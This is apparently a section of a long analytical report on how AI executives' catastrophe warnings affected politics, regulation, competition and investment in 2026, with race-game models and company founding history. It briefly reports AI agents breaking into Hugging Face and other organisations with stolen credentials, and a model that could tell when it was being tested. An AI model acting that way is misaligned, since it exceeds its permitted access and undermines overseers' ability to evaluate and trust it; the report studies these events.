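An article in Fortune (2026) went further than Baker's public relations advice, arguing that airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their marketing because it makes customers think of crashes. But airlines can keep quiet about safety because government inspectors check their aircraft and passengers know that flying is very safe, and AI companies have neither advantage.

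### What it cost Anthropic

Anthropic's relations with the US government did deteriorate, but over several disputes at once.

| Source of friction | What Anthropic or Amodei did | Link to the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 election | Amodei publicly supported Kamala Harris | None |
| State AI laws, 2025 | Opposed a moratorium on them, then endorsed SB 53 | Indirect, since it wanted laws on the risks it described |
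| Chip exports | Supported strong controls | Partial |
| Clark's essay, October 2025 | Called fear of AI appropriate | Direct |
| Military use, early 2026 | Refused to lift limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Slight |

The experience of other AI leaders suggests that warning of catastrophe was not enough to cause a break with the Trump administration. Altman had signed the extinction statement, yet he stood beside Trump at the White House on the president's second day back in office. Musk had warned of extinction for a decade and spent the first months of 2025 working for the administration. Fortune attributed Anthropic's clashes to the company's decision not to follow the new rules of Trump's Washington. The heaviest penalty, the ban on federal contracts, followed the dispute over military use.

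The warnings may have made those disputes more damaging to Anthropic by giving Sacks a ready explanation for everything the company did. They may also have encouraged officials to treat its products as weapons. In June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, another Anthropic model, through what The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3* (2026) describes as an export-control order. Officials who believed Anthropic's claims about the power of its models would naturally want to decide who used them. Amodei kept issuing warnings, but by August he was also praising the administration's reported plans to test frontier models, so the relationship had partly recovered.

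The backlash has done no visible damage to Anthropic's sales. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion by August. Kahn attributes the growth partly to strong demand for its coding tools, and a company choosing a tool for its programmers has little reason to care whether the seller warns of catastrophe. In *Claude was the nice guy of AI*, however, Liu described customers and developers looking for alternatives in May, and mentioned perceived hypocrisy as well as worse model performance and fear of depending on one supplier. Any buyers who left because of the warnings were far outnumbered by those who came for other reasons.

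There is too little evidence on hiring to support a conclusion. Coxon joined from OpenAI during the backlash, but he is one person, and there would be no record of engineers who didn't apply because the company's tone annoyed them.

### Whether other leaders went quiet

Executives kept making alarming predictions about jobs after Sacks attacked Anthropic. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, then at Microsoft, said AI could automate all professional tasks within 18 months, a bolder claim than Amodei's. Altman and Amodei softened their predictions that spring, but Ma connects the change to their planned share sales, so the political attacks may have had little influence on it.

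Talk of catastrophe grew stronger. Within a month of the August exchange, Altman said the industry was in uncharted waters and Amodei asked it to slow down. The Hugging Face break-in had given them a new reason to speak. Without it, the backlash might have made them speak less.

The backlash is more likely to have discouraged people who were already silent from speaking up. Axios reported that executives privately shared Amodei's fears about jobs. Those executives then watched the president's adviser accuse Anthropic of fear-mongering and an investor blame Amodei for local opposition to data centres. An executive at a smaller company, or at one that depended on federal contracts, could reasonably have decided to keep his estimate to himself.

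## Warnings and government action from July to December 2026

The second half of 2026 is the best recent test of whether frank warnings change what governments do. Company heads and their staff gave some of their bluntest warnings in those months and began asking for specific laws. But AI agents had also broken into real organisations that summer, so officials had both the warnings and the break-ins to react to.

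### The break-ins and the July letter

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in mid-July. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) counts 17,600 actions in the attack over two and a half days, too many for investigators to reconstruct by hand. The agents also used stolen credentials to get into four services. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

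Two days before that disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signers wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone.

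The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI down. They did not ask it to slow anything yet, which was a smaller request than the headlines suggested. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, compared the effort to preparing for a storm that a forecaster thinks has a 50% chance of arriving.

Many readers replied that the signatories could simply stop. The AI Daily Brief said that people in the industry take "competitive pressure" to mean a prisoner's dilemma, but everyone else hears an unwillingness to stop making money while rivals carry on. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, objected to the two leading laboratories asking for limits on the whole sector, and doubted that such limits would restrain China. Nate Soares thought the statement fell far short of candour.

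The government's main project that month, a framework for testing AI models, began before the break-ins and the letter, so the letter can't have prompted it. President Trump had signed an executive order in June that set a deadline of 1 August for the framework. In the same week as the letter, nearly every major technology company asked the administration to protect open-source AI, so the letter was not the industry's only request.

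### What the employees added

Jacob Coxon's resignation post on 8 September accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". It had passed 150 million views by 10 September, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). The view count doesn't show how many people read the post, but few statements about AI have spread as widely.

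Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10%. Axios reported that he also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

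Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, also supported the warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano joined OpenAI's board that week, so he was not a complete outsider.

The numbers were not new, since Musk and Amodei had already given similar or higher ones. Several other things may explain why the public paid attention this time:

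- Coxon had given something up. He left about two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and someone trying to profit from the company's valuation would have waited.
- Hubinger and Marks described what their colleagues believed. A chief executive can vouch only for himself, and many people don't believe him.
- Hubinger's admission that there was no plan embarrassed his employer weeks before its share sale.
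- "Kill all humans" is much harder to misunderstand than "really, really badly".

The warnings also came after the break-ins, when they sounded more plausible. Because the speakers, the wording and the circumstances all changed at the same time, nobody can say which mattered most.

A columnist for The Blaze argued in *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) that alarm about AI has become a route to celebrity and political influence, and that Coxon should say which decisions endangered people and give the evidence. The demand for specifics is fair, but the suspicion about fame is weaker, since the columnist also notes that Coxon withdrew from an event with Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon.

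Anthropic's formal assessment was less alarming than what its staff were saying. In August the company had raised its estimate of the risk that its models would go badly wrong, from "very low" to "low". Both judgements can be right, because Hubinger was talking about the next decade. But a legislator who read only the company's report would have learned little about what its researchers feared.

### The September essay and the replies

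Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said his position had hardened because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that a swarm of agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

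He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they could check whether it followed its stated safety practices. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

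Amodei hadn't signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He said this was because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

Altman replied the same day, agreeing that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promising to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk also supported Amodei, and Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work. Altman's promise is the clearest case in these months of one leader's words changing another company's commitments, because he named the essay and copied a specific part of it, though he also said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

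The rest of the plan was harder for the companies to carry out, because an agreement between competitors to slow their products can break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support. In November, lawyers were still advising companies on how to reduce the legal risk, judging by the title of *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

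### How governments answered in September

Trump refused, and Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. That reply was predictable, since Amodei had also asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China. According to Constantin, a senior Pentagon official had already dismissed the warnings from Anthropic's staff as a "doom loop".

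The briefing that Altman and Amodei gave the United Nations Security Council on 23 September obliged its members to do nothing.

Six days later Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

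Trump could sign the accord without changing his mind about a slowdown, because audits and board committees do not limit how capable a model may become. The signatories included Nvidia and Meta, whose leaders had played down the danger. Companies whose leaders had played down the danger also signed Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023.

### The elections and a leaked bill

Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterm elections. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reported that these victories, together with growing public worry about AI's security risks and economic effects, made safety legislation more likely. This doesn't mean that fear of AI decided the elections.

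Anthropic had been lobbying Congress before the vote. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a 37-page draft bill that the company had been showing to congressional staff, which Politico first reported on 16 October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have sought to halt a model. It would have had to ask a federal judge, and could have done so only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluations and incident reporting. After critics objected, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state law.

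If that account is right, Anthropic asked for less in private in October than Amodei asked for in public six weeks later. Tech Trenches treats the private request as what the company really wants. But Anthropic may have limited that request to what it thought a Republican Congress would pass, then asked for more because the elections made a stronger request worthwhile. Its lobbyists' requests to the next Congress should help show which explanation is right.

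### The listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record and valuing the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. Trading began on 19 November, and the shares closed that day at $97.17, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. They fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). Before buying, investors could have read months of warnings from Anthropic's chief executive and many more in its prospectus.

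### What Amodei proposed on 30 November

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei published the second part of his essay, which set out five principles for a federal law. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026), a hostile column, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) both describe the principles.

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents publicly and show sensitive material to evaluators or regulators.
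2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if it found an unacceptable risk, after a defined administrative process.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would work inside companies with employee-like access.
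4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would block the training or deployment of models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they comply with the law.

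Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company takes 120 days to build each model with the help of the last one. It would produce about three generations a year without a wait, and fewer than two with a 90-day wait. If automation cut the building time to 10 days, the wait would reduce output from about 36 generations a year to fewer than four. The rule would therefore slow development most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is when people would have the least time to notice a problem. However, a company could partly make up for the wait by making larger improvements in each generation.

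Anthropic is applying a weaker version to itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as which, and that Amodei named nobody to check that the company observes the 14 days. The exemption for safety work matters a good deal because a company could easily describe the same experiment as either kind of research.

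Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model, from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. According to ABC News, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

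Six weeks is a substantial sacrifice if Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, since it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Outsiders never saw the original November date and can't check when pretraining starts. But Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it was delaying pretraining for more than a month. The delay is probably real, because a company that invented such a statement would risk a lawsuit, though anyone who had read the filing already knew about it.

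### Altman and Brockman's version

Hours later OpenAI published Altman and Brockman's essay. It proposes limits on superintelligence that could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first test would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

They suggest measuring capability with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because the company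 calculates them from its internal code.

The two companies disagree about who should be in charge. Amodei wants a law and an agency that can block a model. Altman and Brockman want shared standards, but do not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. This makes their essay much easier to agree with but less useful to a legislator. Altman did write that limiting AI was "not a natural position for me", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI had also halted some of its own work in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

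That halt also shows why voluntary caution may not be enough. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's new model, Astra, could tell about half the time that they were testing it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

### Why the share price rose

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, adding about $260 billion to the company's value, based on its listing valuation. Several other things happened that day, so a critic could not safely conclude from the rise that investors reward a company for sounding cautious.

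Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption, after days of rumours about a breakthrough. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, treats this news as the largest influence on the share price. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. The market was up too, with the Nasdaq Composite gaining 1.45% according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), and Anthropic had already risen 10.98% on the previous trading day as it recovered from its slump.

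Tech Trenches accepts that nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay, but concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as bad for the company. Even that conclusion is too strong, because the delay might have lowered the price by 3% while the rumours and the index funds raised it by 19%. Investors who had read the October filing may also have already allowed for the delay.

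### The charge of a grab for control

Hot Air argues that Amodei's rules would give power to Anthropic's allies. It says the organisations likely to audit AI companies have financial and personal ties to Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruism movement, so the evaluators would not be independent.

Evaluators from a small field are likely to know the people they evaluate, so a law should include strict rules on conflicts of interest. But under Amodei's plan, government agencies would do the testing or license the testers, so a hostile administration could choose evaluators whom Anthropic disliked. METR, which belongs to the field Hot Air distrusts, also criticised Anthropic's risk report in May.

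Other critics think the plan would control too little. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports its main elements but doubts that they would constrain companies much. He thinks a company could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law but told readers very little. He also writes that companies have not fully kept the promise of employee-like access, because they want to protect their trade secrets. This criticism is more worrying than the charge of fear marketing because it concerns a commitment that Anthropic and OpenAI made only in September.

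### Separating the warnings from the incidents

The break-ins could explain official concern on their own, but they also prompted some of the warnings, including Amodei's September essay. A senator who read the essay and then called for a law might have done so anyway because of the break-ins.

The warnings probably added to public attention. Most of the Engagious focus groups had still not heard of the Hugging Face attack a month later, while Coxon's post reached a very large audience within days. An alarming incident can go unnoticed until somebody explains what it means, and in September employees with inside knowledge explained it.

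The evidence that warnings changed government policy is much weaker. The US government was working on tests before the summer's incidents, and Trump rejected the main request of the September warnings. Sanders called senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" the week after Coxon resigned. The timing is consistent with warnings influencing the political agenda, but a briefing is not a change in policy.

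### What governments had committed to by early December

| Step | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September | Nobody in law |
| Ban on superintelligence, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Proposed | Nobody unless Congress passes it |
| Three bills on technology exports | Under negotiation | Chip and equipment sellers, if passed |
| Amodei's five principles | An outline in an essay | Nobody |
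| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Filed in November | OpenAI, if the state wins |

The export bills had the best prospects, because negotiators were trying to put them into defence legislation that Congress must pass before the end of the year. According to The Business Times, the bills would require closer tracking of Nvidia's chips abroad, restrict the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Amodei and OpenAI supported them. But lawmakers were mainly worried about China and a spying scandal involving Huang, so passing the bills would be weak evidence that talk of catastrophe persuades lawmakers to act. The bills also would not limit what American companies may build.

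Casar thought Amodei's plan did too little. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote on 30 November, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). His own bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

Amodei did not identify a sponsor, committee or bill text for his speed limit. The new Congress may be more willing than the last one to enact such a limit, but any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

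## Effects on investment and on races between companies and states

Rival companies, foreign governments and investors heard the leaders' warnings too. They could conclude that AI will soon be immensely powerful, which is a reason to build it quickly, or that it may kill everyone, which is a reason to hold back. A warning's effect therefore depends on which claim they act on, and on whether holding back would make them any safer.

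### A small model of a race

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to race towards advanced AI or hold back. Winning is worth 100, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. A rival who holds back while the other races loses 50, and if neither races, nothing changes. A catastrophe, whoever causes it, replaces these gains and losses with a loss of 1,000 for each rival. These figures are invented.

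Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if only one of them races. A rival who holds back can expect 0.9 × (−50) − 0.1 × 1,000, or −145. If he races too and the risk rises to p, he can expect (1 − p) × 50 − p × 1,000. He therefore does better by racing as long as p is below about 18.6%, even though he knows that racing makes disaster more likely.

The table shows what each choice is worth to him if a second racer raises the risk to 15%.

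| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| He holds back | 0 | −145 |
| He races | −10 | −107.5 |

Both rivals would be much better off if neither raced, and neither wants to race if the other holds back. But each will race if it expects the other to, so a warning can't stop them unless it also changes what they expect of each other.

The result is worse if one company's restraint doesn't lower the risk, perhaps because a single determined rival is enough to cause the disaster. The expected loss from catastrophe is then the same whether the company races or not, so it cancels out of the comparison. If p is the probability of catastrophe, racing is better by 100 × (1 − p), which is positive for any risk short of certainty. Companies would therefore keep racing even if they all believed the warning.

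A single figure for p(doom) therefore omits what a competitor most needs to know: how much his own decision changes the risk. If the risk with one racer were 25% instead of 10%, a competitor would still gain by joining the race until the total risk passed about 32%. He would tolerate an increase of about 7 percentage points instead of nearly 9, so a much more alarming forecast would hardly change his behaviour.

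The claim that AI will be powerful has a larger effect on the incentive to race. Suppose a speech convinces both rivals that AI matters twice as much as they had thought, so that winning is worth 200 and falling behind costs 100. At a 10% risk, racing alone is now worth +80 instead of −10. Mutual restraint is no longer stable, because each rival would gain by breaking it. To cancel that effect, the speech would also have to raise their estimate of the risk from a lone racer to about 17%.

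### When greater danger makes racing more attractive

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar result with a model from finance. Two players are developing AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it before the other does. Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each player. If the loser gets no share of the benefits, the payoffs are:

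- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so a player prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But a player expects to gain from deploying AGI only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose.

For example, let I be 10, π be 0.9 and D be 1,000. Each player wants to deploy first once V passes about 11, but deployment is worth the risk only once V passes about 122. If D doubles, the first threshold stays at about 11 and the second rises to about 233, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the suicide region without deterring anyone.

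In Tan's simple model of a nuclear standoff, a country that does not strike first stays safe, so a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. But a company that holds back from AGI would still suffer if its rival's system went wrong.

In the model, a company that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium equals D multiplied by the difference between the company's estimates of its own chance of safety and its rival's, so it grows with how bad the company thinks a catastrophe would be. In the same example, a company that thinks its own AGI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 85% has a premium of 50. That exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so the company would want to deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing.

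This is the builders' defence in mathematical form, and Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as having reasoned this way. But the premium depends on what a company believes about itself, so if both companies think they are the safer one, both will hurry even though at least one of them is wrong.

The result also depends on Tan's strong assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything and that the rival is about to deploy anyway. If the loser kept a share of the benefits, a competitor would gain less by rushing. In the example, the suicide region disappears once the loser's share reaches about 48%. Tan therefore suggests agreements to share the benefits, along with legal liability for unsafe deployment.

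Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the prize for winning remains. The events of summer 2026 only partly support this prediction. After the break-ins, OpenAI paused some of its work and Amodei called for slower progress. But the pauses ended within weeks, and the companies were still competing.

The findings are more hopeful for rivals who have not yet started racing. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled this stage and found that cooperation can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Likewise, in the small model above, racing alone is no longer worthwhile once the risk from one racer passes about 9%, and each rival will then hold back if he trusts the other to do so. A warning that raises their estimates from 5% to 10% could therefore lead both to hold back, if it comes early and they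 can check on each other.

### How fear helped to found the companies

The early history of OpenAI shows people reasoning much as these models predict. Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's blog made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015, three months after his blog post on the danger of AI, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop its development and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

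A month later Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He also advised delaying a public letter about regulation until the project was under way, when he could release it with a message about the constraints the world needed "now that we are doing this".

OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, more than any other rival. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". This fear raised spending. Musk had already insisted that OpenAI announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that it would not sound "hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. When Altman heard that DeepMind planned large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000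 to $200,000 a year.

OpenAI's founders also came to fear each other. In a 2017 email published by Tech Emails, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that he and Brockman shared Musk's worry that "Demis could create an AGI dictatorship". He used this shared worry to argue that Musk should not have that much control either. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded xAI, which he presented as a corrective to OpenAI and Google.

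Anthropic began in a similar way. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they felt its leaders weren't taking the technology's dangers seriously enough. He called the years since almost "a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. Anthropic also competed with OpenAI for engineers, chips and customers.

Fear of AI's dangers influenced the pace of research as well as who did it. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that after GPT-2, Amodei, who was still at OpenAI, argued that these possible dangers were a reason to scale up the model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, since a longer lead would give OpenAI more time to make it safe. This led to GPT-3. According to Hao, DeepMind put more resources into language models in response, and alarmed researchers at Google and Meta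 asked their managers for similar support. The added competition probably left everyone, including OpenAI, with less time to work on safety.

In February 2023 Altman posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to found OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, and Yudkowsky says he advised against founding OpenAI. But the emails support the point that a warning can attract the people it is meant to deter, if they accept that AI is powerful and dangerous but not that they should refrain from building it.

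This evidence has two limits. First, the founders were responding mainly to books, blogs and private conversations, because the companies that now issue warnings were small or did not exist. Public talk of AGI was then more of a handicap than a sales pitch. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman saying that in 2014 people "were afraid to talk to me" because he wanted to start an AGI project. Second, somebody else might have started the race a little later. In 2017, Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. But Hao argues that neither Google nor Chinese companies put huge sums into language models until ChatGPT showed that they would sell. If she is right, fear of Google probably brought the race forward, but by an unknown amount.

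### The lead over China

Leaders who talk of AI's dangers usually also talk of keeping ahead of China. In July 2024, Altman wrote in the Washington Post, in *Who will control the future of AI?*, that the choice was between a democratic and an authoritarian vision of AI, with no third option. That October, in his hopeful essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply of chips, limiting its adversaries' access to them and scaling up quickly. He also told the Council on Foreign Relations that whoever dominates AI "will have military and economic dominance everywhere".

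In the small model, officials might take such claims as a reason to race whatever the danger. If a country that falls behind loses 500 instead of 50, because it would lose its independence, joining the race is the better choice until the total risk passes about 57%. Vance's fear of "enslavement" to Chinese-controlled AI follows similar reasoning. A company leader who puts the chance of disaster at 25% and also predicts total dominance for the winner gives officials a reason to accept that risk.

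Amodei argues that denying chips to China would let democracies slow down safely. If he is right, his two messages support each other. But a lead reduces the risk only if the country ahead uses it to work on safety, and the country behind has a strong reason to speed up in the meantime.

American government documents also use the language of dominance. In January 2025 Trump signed an executive order making it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". The AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology companies, cites the order in its discussion of the "race to AGI". The administration's AI plan that July was titled *Winning the Race*. In November 2024, before Trump took office, a congressional commission on China had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Altman had made the same comparison in private nine years earlier.

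Talk of an AI race is older than the leaders' recent warnings, and people using the same phrase does not show who influenced whom. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), drafted in November 2017, examined the risks of both the race narrative and a real race, including less attention to safety and a greater chance of conflict. A government that believes it is in a race can cut corners even if its supposed rival is not racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration.

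Some of the loudest promoters of the race with China dismiss talk of extinction. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies making the case for racing in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes Marc Andreessen's claim, from an essay in which he also argued against AI safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI is that China "wins global dominance". Washington would therefore have heard the argument for racing even if Amodei and Altman had never mentioned catastrophe. Their warnings may have made winning seem more valuable, because people who admit they fear a technology sound more credible about its power.

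In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned the claim that the United States and China were racing towards superintelligence. He found little evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and feared that American talk of a race could start one.

China's public documents partly support him. Its national AI plan of July 2017 called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but it did not describe a contest for superintelligence. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through industry and public services. However, public plans can't rule out a secret programme, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek say they want to build AGI.

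China can also influence American companies. When the New York Times reported China's 2017 plan, Musk sent the article to Brockman and Sutskever. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives*, he wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and proposed turning the non-profit into a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually into a government project. China was not the main reason for the change. Nine days earlier, Sutskever had written that OpenAI needed to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that this would take a great deal of capital.

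### What investors were buying

Some of the first money for OpenAI and Anthropic came from people who were worried about AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has spent years warning about extinction, led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. The next year FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who shared many of these concerns, invested $500 million in Anthropic. Anthropic had no commercial product at the time, so fear of AI, and trust that the founders shared it, explain these investments much better than revenue does.

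Such donors and investors could not provide the money that AI companies came to need. By the end of 2018, Musk was telling OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", in an email quoted by Fortune (2024). Companies and funds with that much money generally wanted a return and were attracted by claims about power. In a 2023 presentation to investors, obtained by TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank told his shareholders in 2024 that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence, and the next year SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI.

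An investor, like a competitor, can discount the danger because abstaining would not remove it. Suppose that a stake in an AI company is worth 100, and a speech persuades him that AI will be twice as valuable but has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The stake is now worth 0.9 × 200, or 180. He might also die in the catastrophe, but he would face that risk whether or not he bought the shares, so it doesn't affect his decision. In this more exact version of criti-hype, a sincere warning of extinction can raise a company's value if it also raises expectations of what the company will be worth should humanity survive.

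Market prices offer some evidence on whether warnings have had this effect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to make them very rich soon, or to kill them. In either case people have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates. In 2023 they thought rates were too low for investors to be expecting either outcome soon.

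*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's simple economic model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely. The drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that each release convinced investors that AGI was about to transform or end the world. But the study covered releases rather than speeches, and bond buyers are not the people who fund AI companies.

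A speech would be harder to study in the same way. Leaders often speak in the week their company launches a model, and other news can move the price on the same day. A good test would need many warnings given when nothing else about the company had changed.

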